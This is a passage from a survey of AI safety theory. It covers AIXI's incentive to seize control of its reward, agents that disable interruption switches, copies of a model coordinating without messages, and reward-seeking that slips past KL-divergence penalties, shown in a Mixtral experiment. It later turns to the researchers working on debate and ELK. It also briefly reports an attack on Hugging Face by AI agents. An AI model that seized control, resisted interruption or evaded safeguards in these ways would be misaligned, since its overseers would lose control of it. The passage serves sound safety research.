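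Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument depends on several assumptions. The agent must be at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about its environment, and it must plan rationally under uncertainty. It must not start with a strong bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended. Testing the hypotheses must require few resources, taking control must be physically possible, and the agent must be able to beat the people who oppose it. AIXI meets the conditions about reasoning by definition, but whether a trained network meets them is an empirical question.

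### Whether trained agents seek reward

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, grants that AIXI would kill people and seize its reward, but doubts that this matters in practice. He knows of no real training process that approaches AIXI as it improves. In the methods he has in mind, reward changes the network so that it behaves more as it did just before the reward arrived. Suppose a developer rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. Training then strengthens the decisions about rubbish and bins that led the robot to do so. The robot may later work out that a button controls its reward. Pressing it would retrain the robot to want the button pressed, and the rubbish would stay on the floor, so a robot that cares about rubbish has a reason to leave the button alone.

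One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects equally for anything that correlates with reward. If the goal in training is always the only red object, training also favours agents that seek red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet people mostly pursue other things.

Cohen replied in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* that some tasks can't be done well without trying to get reward. Suppose an agent plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to form hypotheses about what produces reward in each new game, test them, and act on the best one. An agent that learned this strategy would find that it also works elsewhere. Cohen also rejected the comparison with people, because people have innate drives that reinforcement learning didn't create.

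The reply is convincing for tasks where reward is the only clue to the goal, but it doesn't settle what the agent would do if it could get reward without winning. If playing well was the only way to get reward in every training game, an agent that wanted to win and used reward as evidence of winning would have received as much reward as an agent that wanted reward. The same problem arises with the two reporters in the vault story, since the training data fit both. Turner and Cohen therefore disagree mostly about which kind of agent training tends to produce, and AIXI can't settle this because Hutter defined it to maximise reward.

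Turner later specified that his post was about model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour without a model of the environment. A system that predicts future reward and searches for plans that increase it is closer to AIXI, and his objection is weaker for such a system.

### Interruptions and cautious designs

People may need to stop an agent while it is still learning. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for a day's work outdoors and 0.6 for a day's work indoors. It rains on half the days, and when it does, the operator brings the robot inside before it earns anything. Outdoor work then yields an average reward of 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors. It could also learn to disable the switch that the operator uses to interrupt it.

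In a 2016 paper, Orseau and Armstrong called an agent safely interruptible if it ends up behaving as though it would never be interrupted. They treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's behaviour, not as part of the task. Q-learning, a standard method, already has this property under suitable conditions. It estimates what an action is worth if the agent does its best afterwards, so a forced stop doesn't make the interrupted work look worse. A related method, Sarsa, bases its estimates on what the agent actually did next, and needs a small change to become safely interruptible. Orseau and Armstrong also proved that an ideal, incomputable learner can be safely interruptible in any deterministic computable environment.

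This removes the agent's incentive to resist interruptions to avoid losing reward. But an agent that ignores interruptions when it plans also has no reason to keep the switch working, and might break it by accident. The proofs also describe the agent's behaviour after enough learning, while a developer may need the switch most at the beginning.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter tried to remove an agent's incentive to take control. Their agent works in a sealed room with a human operator and maximises only the reward in the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode, so anything the agent causes outside comes too late to affect that reward. They prove that the agent eventually stops seeking power outside the room. The proof assumes that any program wrongly linking the agent's reward to outside events uses more memory than the correct program, so the agent can learn to disregard it. The design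 limits the agent to work that one operator can judge from inside the room.

In another 2020 paper, Cohen and Hutter made the agent pessimistic. It keeps a set of plausible environments, judges each plan by the environment in which it does worst, and chooses the plan with the best worst-case result. With ten presses left on the two-button machine and both programs in the set, always pressing left earns 5 for certain, while trying right first might earn only 4.5. The pessimistic agent therefore presses left and never learns that the right button is better, so it sometimes has to hand control to a human mentor, who may try it. If the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, avoid causing any event of a given kind that has never happened before, without its designers having to list the events that worry them.

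### How much depends on the choice of machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so AIXI's weights depend on the universal machine $U$. This matters little for prediction. Any universal machine can run programs written for another if it first loads a translator of fixed length, so the choice changes the bounds on Solomonoff's predictor only by a constant. With bad initial weights, the predictor makes some early mistakes, but its weights improve as it sees more data.

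AIXI chooses its own data, so it may never see the evidence that would correct it. For example, suppose AIXI also considers a third program for the two-button machine, in which the left button pays 0.5 but a single press of the right button stops all payments for good. With ten presses remaining, trying the right button was worth 5.6 in expectation without this program. If the new program has weight $h$, trying the right button is worth only $5.6(1-h)$, which is less than the 5 from always pressing left once $h$ exceeds about 11%. AIXI then presses left every time. All three programs predict the same result from pressing left, so their weights never change and AIXI never learns whether the right button would stop the payments.

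Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that unlucky or malicious choices of the universal machine can make AIXI misbehave drastically. They also showed that Pareto optimality, a supposed mark of AIXI's quality, means very little. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. In the class of all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal, even one that does nothing, because some environment rewards exactly what that policy does. The intelligence measure that Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007 also depends on the choice of universal machine, which makes it entirely subjective.

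This weakens safety arguments that rely on AIXI being the best possible agent. The argument about the camera is less affected, because it requires only an agent that gives both hypotheses reasonable weight and can test them. But a badly chosen machine could also make AIXI expect such bad results from touching the card that it never does so.

### Putting the agent inside the world

AIXI has to evaluate infinitely many programs, some of which never finish, and no algorithm can always tell which. AIXI is therefore incomputable, but it considers only computable environments, so it has no hypothesis in which something in the environment runs AIXI. This means it can't accurately represent its own hardware, a copy of itself or an equally capable opponent. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call agents like AIXI "dualistic" because they stand outside their environments and are made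 of "a more powerful sort of stuff".

An agent has a grain of truth if its hypotheses include the true one. Two AIXI agents that interact don't have this property. Adding each agent to the other's hypotheses seems to lead to a contradiction, like that of a program that predicts whether it will output 1 and then does the opposite, which makes any prediction it makes wrong.

Reflective oracles, introduced by Fallenstein and colleagues in 2015, avoid the contradiction by sometimes answering at random. Unlike the oracle in debate, they don't stand for human judgement. A program can ask the oracle whether some program, which may itself use the oracle, outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. When the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random. The contrary program asks whether it will itself output 1 with probability greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and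 1 if it is no. If the oracle says yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, so the random answer is allowed.

In 2016, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used reflective oracles to define a class of environments that contains the agents acting in it. This solves the problem of self-reference and lets an agent reason about others like itself. But the oracles are themselves incomputable, so no one could build such an agent.

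*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) goes further by making the agent predict its own actions as well as its percepts. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent. The agent's actions therefore give it evidence about other agents that may resemble it.

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. An agent that treats the other player's choice as fixed does better by defecting, whatever that choice is. But if the players are similar programs, an agent may believe that the other will make the same choice as itself with probability $p$. It then expects $3p$ from cooperating and $5-4p$ from defecting, so it cooperates if $p$ is more than 5/7 (about 71%), as it is for exact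 copies, where $p$ is 1.

This is evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news to learn you had taken. The main alternative, causal decision theory, counts only what an action causes, and recommends defecting even against a copy of yourself. Philosophers still disagree about which is rational. Meulemans and colleagues defend the evidential view for embedded agents, arguing that similarity between agents is real information. Their version of AIXI also gives more weight to universes with similar agents, since a program needs fewer bits to describe one agent twice than two unrelated ones.

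Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the agents have a grain of truth, their behaviour converges to an equilibrium in which each does nearly the best it can according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices relate to others'. Those beliefs can be wrong about what would happen if an agent acted differently. Their proof that a universal agent can have a grain of truth builds on reflective oracles. The agent still exchanges actions and percepts with the rest of its universe one step at a time, so the theory covers self-prediction more fully than physical damage or modification. The cooperation result is relevant to safety because developers run many copies of the same model. If trained models reason this way, copies could coordinate without exchanging messages.

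### Other goals, and an agent without a world model

If rewards are the problem, researchers could give the agent a different goal. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to a wide class of utility functions, which assign a value to the agent's whole history of actions and percepts. This extension has to handle programs that stop producing predictions partway through. They are among the programs AIXI considers because no algorithm can remove them all.

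One interpretation is that the agent might die. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, a reward at step $t$ is weighted by $2^{-t}$. A safe action gives a reward of 1 each time, while a risky one gives 2 but has a 50% chance of killing the agent before it receives the reward. Always choosing the safe action has a value of 1, and always choosing the risky one has a value of 2/3. This interpretation makes the agent cautious when rewards are positive, but if every reward is negative and death counts as zero, the agent may prefer to die.

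Wyeth and Hutter find it equally natural to treat the missing predictions as ignorance about what comes next. They calculate expected utility with a tool from the theory of imprecise probability that in effect assumes the worst about what the agent can't predict. For ordinary AIXI, this gives the usual value. For other utility functions, the two interpretations can give different values, and the value under the ignorance interpretation is somewhat easier to compute.

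The extension lets a designer specify a goal directly, but the goal still depends on what the agent perceives. Many of these agents would therefore also have an incentive to use a delusion box, as Ring and Orseau found for the goal-seeking agent. The designer also still has to write down the right utility function.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, changed the agent's method instead. Earlier agents with comparable guarantees all used a model of the environment, while most practical reinforcement learning does without one. Their agent, AIQI, works as follows:

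1. For some of its past actions, it records the total reward it received over the next $H$ steps.
2. It considers a large class of programs that predict such totals, and weights them by how well they have done so far.
3. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted total.
4. With a small fixed probability, it takes a random action.

Kim and Lee prove that AIQI eventually comes within any chosen distance $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable value, provided its settings are right and its class of predictors includes the true one. AIXI always picks its actions deterministically, and no agent that does so can match this guarantee for small $\varepsilon$.

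The guarantee is odd from a safety point of view because it compares the agent with the best that is still possible from its current situation. An agent that has destroyed its own prospects through a random action can therefore count as optimal. The proof also doesn't answer Turner's objection about how trained networks come to have goals, because AIQI, despite having no model of the world, explicitly predicts reward and picks the action that should bring the most.

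### From the theory to a language model

The first notable attempt to run something like AIXI was a Monte Carlo approximation by Veness and colleagues in 2011. They replaced the class of all programs with a much smaller class of predictors that could be averaged quickly, and replaced exhaustive planning with random sampling of possible futures. The same program learned several small games from experience alone, including tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a partly hidden version of Pac-Man. It was a toy system on the four-step scale and is now mainly of historical interest.

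Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that modern AI was arguably "not mainly driven by Universal AI theory". The group includes three long-standing contributors to the theory, Hutter, Shane Legg and Laurent Orseau. They compare it to thermodynamics, which doesn't specify how to build an engine. They also suggest that training a large network to predict text can be seen as a limited approximation of Solomonoff's predictor, but developers had already found that this method worked before it was interpreted this way.

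The theory has had a more direct use in studying a common safeguard. Developers often train a language model with reinforcement learning while penalising it for moving away from a base model, which has only learned to predict text. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=\sum_x\pi(x)\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\beta(x)},$$

where $\pi(x)$ and $\beta(x)$ are the probabilities that the trained model and the base model produce the text $x$. The unit is the nat. With a budget of 10 nats, the trained model can always do something that the base model does about once in 22,000 tries, since $e^{10}\approx22{,}000$.

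*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the base model only imitates people, the penalty for diverging from it may not rule out actions people would never take. If the base model were a trusted person, the penalty would rule out anything that person would never do, because the divergence would be infinite. But suppose people never take a certain action, and an imitator that isn't quite sure gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. A trained model that also takes it 1 time in 1,000 has zero divergence from the imitator, even though its divergence from the people is infinite.

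Reward-seeking can exploit this uncertainty much more strongly. The proof imagines an ideal imitator that weights programs as Solomonoff's predictor does:

1. Take any program in the imitator's mixture.
2. Write a second program that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and then looks for a plan with nearly the highest possible reward.
3. The second program is longer by some number of bits, $\Delta$, which covers descriptions of the reward and the event, the search, and a number that tells the search when to stop.
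4. The event has never happened, so the data fit both programs equally well. The second keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the first one's weight.
5. Once the event happens, an agent can follow the reward-seeking plan for the rest of its life at a total cost of at most about $\Delta$ bits.

If $\Delta$ is 29 bits, the penalty is about 20 nats, no matter how well the people in the training data behaved. More data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that haven't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't happened yet grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They give the example of self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

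The program lengths depend on the choice of universal machine, so nobody can use the theorem to calculate a safe budget for a real model. Cohen and colleagues tested the idea on Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The trained agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the base model played the student. The agent's reward was a score from 0 to 1 for how positive the student's replies were, with an empty reply scoring 0.5. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the agent had a total budget of 10 or 20 nats.

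The agent learned to give empty replies. With a 20-nat budget, it used much of it to make the first few replies empty. The base model was then likely to continue the pattern, so the remaining empty replies used little of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it established the pattern less reliably, though it used almost all its budget trying. In longer conversations with the same 20-nat budget, a larger share of its replies were empty, even though the average divergence per token was lower.

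Cohen and colleagues had another language model, GPT-3.5, compare pairs of conversations.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model and 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent and 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

The experiment uses a real language model, the third step of the scale, but tests only part of the argument. It shows that an agent can use a small budget to push an imitator into simple behaviour that people would rarely show. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't confirm the link between high reward and simplicity, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to this reward. The agent didn't wait for an unprecedented event either. They base their estimate that real teachers would fall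 silent in fewer than one in 22,000 conversations on what seems plausible, and didn't count cases in Mixtral's training data. They did only seven training runs and discarded one because the agent had learned too little.

In this argument, the danger comes from adding reinforcement learning to an imitator. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced system that only imitates people would probably not cause human extinction. The 2024 paper proposes keeping some of that safety by using a pessimistic imitator as the base model. This imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis gives it. Suppose three such hypotheses give a person a 30%, 20% and 0% chance of pressing a button, and a 70%, 80% and 100% chance of waiting. The imitator then presses with probability 0%, waits with probability 70%, and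 asks a person for help with the remaining 30%.

If the true description of the trusted person is among the plausible hypotheses, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than that person would. The penalty is then at least as strict as one based on the person directly, and it rules out any action the person would never take. The imitator also asks for help less and less often as it learns. Computing it exactly is infeasible, and Cohen and colleagues knew of no practical approximation and no leading language model trained in this way. A group of separately trained models might stand in for the set of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because all the models might miss the same possibility.

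## Who came from outside, and why

The safety literature on AIXI comes mostly from people who already studied universal AI. Hutter, who defined AIXI, later co-wrote papers on how it depends on the choice of machine, how it pursues reward, and how more cautious variants behave. More people seem to have moved from this theory into the rest of alignment than the other way. For example, Shane Legg, Jan Leike and Tom Everitt, who had all worked on universal AI, co-wrote a 2018 paper on reward modelling that Guan and colleagues cite as an approach to scalable oversight.

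Debate, single-prover proofs and superposition have drawn people from other fields. Six papers from 2026 show who some of these people are, through their authors' affiliations, earlier publications and acknowledgements. This sample leaves out anyone who tried one of these problems and gave up, and each paper cites only part of its authors' earlier work.

| Newcomers | Home field | Papers on these problems | Co-author already in alignment on the first paper |
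|---|---|---|---|
| Liyan Chen, Kalai, Xi | Cryptography | Kalai and Xi two, Chen one | None |
| Guan, Rothblum | Cryptography | One each | None, though Kalai and Xi had already written on the problem |
| Newman, Szegedy | Complexity theory | One each | Four, from Google DeepMind and UK AISI |
| Lijie Chen, Li, Xun | Complexity theory | Two each | Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras |
| Lechner, Sabato, Urner | Learning theory | One each | Unclear |
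| Jasper, King, Mixon | Frame theory | One each | Unclear |

Five of these 16 people have written more than one paper on the subject. The counts for Lijie Chen, Li and Xun include the paper on prover-estimator debate. Two entries are unclear because Vinayak Pathak, who wrote with the learning theorists, and Michael Ivanitskiy, who wrote with the frame theorists, can be classified in more than one way. Pathak has funding from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder in San Francisco, and Ivanitskiy had support from MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers, but this doesn't show how long either had worked on alignment.

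A few people arrived earlier. Daniel Murfet, who came from algebraic geometry, helped write the 2023 study of jumps between polygons in the toy model. Elad Hazan, who works on online learning, co-wrote a 2023 paper on how debaters could learn to play well when there are too many possible arguments to list. One of his co-authors, Angelica Chen, had worked on a 2022 debate experiment with human judges. Hazan wrote on the subject again in 2025 with two other people, and Lechner and colleagues describe his two papers as perhaps the closest to their own.

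### Problems the newcomers already had

Guan had already encountered the main obstacle to single-prover proofs. Cryptographers often model a hash function as a random oracle and want short proofs about computations that use it. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan showed in a paper at TCC, a cryptography conference, that such proofs can't exist in general. Chen and colleagues faced the same obstacle when the oracle stood for human judgement. Guan then worked with Kalai and Xi on the next paper.

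Kalai and Rothblum had also done closely related work. In 2015 Kalai co-wrote a paper in the *Journal of the ACM* on interactive proofs in which both the prover and the verifier do a manageable amount of work. The fast prover in Guan and colleagues' theorem relies on an encoding method that Rothblum and three others presented at CRYPTO, another cryptography conference, in 2026. Rothblum also helped build Flock, the proof system that the team used to measure how much time rewinding saves.

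The complexity theorists also fit the pattern. Szegedy co-wrote one of the papers behind the PCP theorem, which shows that a verifier can check a suitably written proof by reading only a few of its bits. The work he joined on debate measures how few bits a judge has to read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use Newman's 1991 theorem to replace a judge who tosses coins with one who doesn't. They also adapt a game that Karchmer and Wigderson devised to study circuits, which gives a second limit on the number of bits the judge has to read, equal to the circuit's depth plus one.

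Li, Xun and Lijie Chen built their debate protocol on fractional block sensitivity. They note that its dual, the set of weights Bob uses to choose a sub-claim, is essentially a measure that Aaronson defined in a 2008 paper on quantum certificates. They add that a known theory of how such measures combine gives the same lower bound on human answers when the questions at the bottom are independent.

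Lechner and Sabato had already used trees of possible exchanges to analyse another kind of interactive learning, in a paper for a 2026 conference on learning theory. Debate was similar enough for the same kind of tree to work, but it raised a new difficulty because the earlier method only worked if the learner could see its own losses.

Jasper and Mixon had published on equiangular tight frames in *Applied and Computational Harmonic Analysis*. Mixon had also co-written a 2022 paper on neural collapse. In neural collapse, the last layer of a classifier trained for a very long time forms such a frame. Ivanitskiy and colleagues use the heading "Frames and sparsity insist on themselves". Murfet's case is similar, since singular learning theory applies algebraic geometry to statistics.

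Some of this similarity is unavoidable, because theorists prove things with the tools they know. The evidence from Guan is stronger, because the earlier theorem settled the same question for a different oracle. But similarity alone isn't enough to attract outsiders. AIXI draws on two large fields, Bayesian statistics and the theory of computation, yet few people from either seem to have taken up its safety questions.

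Similarity also doesn't explain the timing. The mathematics behind debate dates from 1981 and the proposal from 2018, so complexity theorists could have started working on it eight years before most of them did.

### Colleagues and published problems

Newman and Szegedy had colleagues inside alignment, as their four co-authors worked at Google DeepMind or the UK AI Security Institute. Lijie Chen, Li and Xun seem to have come to the field differently, by repairing the proof about prover-estimator debate. They could do this from outside because the theorem was stated precisely enough that an error could be identified.

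Kalai, Xi and Liyan Chen wrote their first paper without anyone from an alignment group, but they had a published problem to work on. In June 2025, Irving and Simon Marshall of the UK AI Security Institute argued on the AI Alignment Forum that a proof must still hold when an oracle is added if it is to be relevant to AI safety. The reference list in Guan and colleagues' paper says that this post and Barnes's 2020 post on obfuscated arguments were both accessed on 26 June 2025, about a year before the first single-prover paper appeared. A clear statement of the problem may have given the researchers much of the help they would have got from a collaborator, though the list can't show whether the researchers also talked to each other.

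Interest can then spread within a university. Guan, Kalai and Xi, all at MIT, thank Ryan Williams and Nathan Sheffield in their paper for discussing which properties of proof systems matter for scalable oversight.

Papers rarely explain how their authors chose a subject, and first-hand accounts are scarce. By his own account, Aaronson moved to OpenAI first and then looked for problems that suit theorists. He is also connected to later work through Li, who was supported by a Coefficient Giving grant to Aaronson. Li works at the University of Texas at Austin, where Aaronson is a professor.

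Concern about AI may be another motive. Lechner and colleagues cite the 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as a sign that alignment is hard in practice. This is weak evidence of their motive, since researchers begin almost every paper by saying that its problem matters.

### What the money paid for

UK AISI's Alignment Project, which gives research grants, and the US National Science Foundation supported Guan and colleagues. Rothblum also received money from ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. ARIA and Coefficient Giving supported Pathak's work on learning through debate.

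Other newcomers relied on ordinary research funding. National Science Foundation grants supported Jasper, Mixon and Xun, and a US Air Force fellowship programme supported King. Lechner, Sabato and Urner used Canadian public money, and OpenAI gave their team access to its models. So at least the frame theorists did not need money set aside for alignment. An acknowledgement doesn't show whether a grant persuaded someone to change subject or paid for work they had already chosen.

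The ELK contest is the best test of what money alone can do. In the first round, the Alignment Research Center evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and paid eight of the entrants, about a third. The announcements don't give the contestants' fields, so they don't show how many were outsiders. Some early participants seem to have known the organisers already. A post about approaches missing from the original report credits "Davidad, Rohin, Ramana, and John Maxwell", mostly without surnames.

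The contest led to no visible series of theorems by people from another field, as might be expected without an agreed definition. The prize money may still have brought people into alignment more generally. Sam Marks, who won the largest prize in the first round, later worked on sparse autoencoders. The Alignment Research Center's second contest will be a more informative test because anyone can check the answers to its question.

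### Results for the home field

A theorist also needs results that colleagues will value, and several of the 2026 papers offer some. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point frame theorists to their result on the balance of signs in equiangular tight frames. Their paper ends with the conflict-of-interest and data-sharing statements that journals require, which suggests they meant to submit it to a journal. Guan and colleagues say rewinding could be useful whenever the verifier controls the prover's computer, for example when the prover runs on trusted hardware or in a virtual machine. Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer complexity theorists a new approach to circuit lower bounds.

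The authors hope their fields will want these results. None of the six papers includes a notice of acceptance by a journal or conference. Earlier formal work on debate and interactive proofs often appeared at machine-learning conferences, including doubly-efficient debate at ICML in 2024 and neural interactive proofs at ICLR in 2025. If theory journals and conferences do not want such papers, a young researcher would take a risk by writing a second one.

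Of the four explanations, similarity to an existing problem best explains which fields people came from. It was present in every case that drew outsiders and missing from ELK in 2022. Colleagues, grants and published problems more plausibly explain why so many people came in 2026, but UK AISI provided all three, so this sample can't separate their effects.

### The pull towards what people can prove

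One objection to clean abstractions is that they draw effort towards what researchers can prove and away from what matters. Lechner and colleagues raise it against debate theory for neglecting training, and Turner raises a similar one against AIXI for being far from real training. In Aaronson's version, theorems about provers assume there is already a precise claim to verify, when finding that claim is the hard part.

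Some of the formal work supports the objection. Ivanitskiy and colleagues consider only which features are active, not how strongly, an approach they call "simple enough to allow for theory". They have good reason to rule out weak features, because a network can't reliably distinguish a very weak feature from an absent one. But a later layer of a real network may depend on how strong a feature is. Insiders make similar choices. For example, Friedl and colleagues left ontology mismatch out of their theorems about ELK.

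Newcomers have also found and changed bad assumptions. The best example is the assumption that a debater is truthful, which Chen and colleagues designed their proofs to do without. Lechner and colleagues challenged two more, that debaters should simply try to win and that the judge makes no mistakes. Li and colleagues worked out what is lost by treating human judgement as a black box.

Removing an assumption usually meant adding another. Single-prover proofs don't need a truthful debater, but they do need a computation that someone can write down in advance, and either that computation must be robust or the oracle must be a low-degree polynomial. Li and colleagues note that their own debaters can break a question down as they go, and conclude that neither framework covers everything the other does. The newcomers also disagree about whether the two AI systems should be opponents. Lechner and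 colleagues think training them to cooperate might be promising.

The reply is convincing about a model's explicit assumptions. A cryptographer can read that one debater must be truthful, doubt it, and try to prove a result without it. The objection is stronger where the abstraction leaves something out. In both single-prover papers, for example, the oracle's answers are correct by definition. A better proof could make the verifier more efficient, but it could not show that the people behind the oracle had judged well.

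### The five cases compared

For each abstraction, the table gives the furthest step that any work has reached, which is often further than the step reached by its strongest theorem. Debate may deserve a higher place. Li and colleagues describe the large-scale training of DeepSeekMath-V2, a mathematical model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, as debate-like, because one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. If that counts as debate, a developer has already used debate in training. The table leaves this example out because a chain of criticism is not necessarily a contest between two sides with opposed rewards.

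| Case | Fields drawn | Strongest theorem | Furthest reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Complexity theory, learning theory | Bob catches a lie in a robust argument with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$, and no black-box protocol does much better (Li and colleagues) | Real language model, in Google DeepMind's training experiment |
| Single-prover proofs and prover-verifier games | Cryptography | A verifier that can rewind the prover can check a robust computation with about $1/\varepsilon$ oracle queries (Guan and colleagues) | Toy system for rewinding; real language model for OpenAI's prover-verifier game |
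| Toy model of superposition | Frame theory, algebraic geometry | The exact number of active features that an equiangular tight frame can always recover (Ivanitskiy and colleagues) | Theorem only for this result; real language model for sparse autoencoders |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Unknown for the contest | Training that can't distinguish between equally capable models may produce one that predicts the evaluator's verdict (Friedl and colleagues) | Real language model, with errors or secrets that researchers planted |
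| AIXI | Few; mostly people already in universal AI | After an unprecedented event, an agent can seek reward while staying close to an ideal imitator (Cohen and colleagues) | Real language model, for part of the argument |
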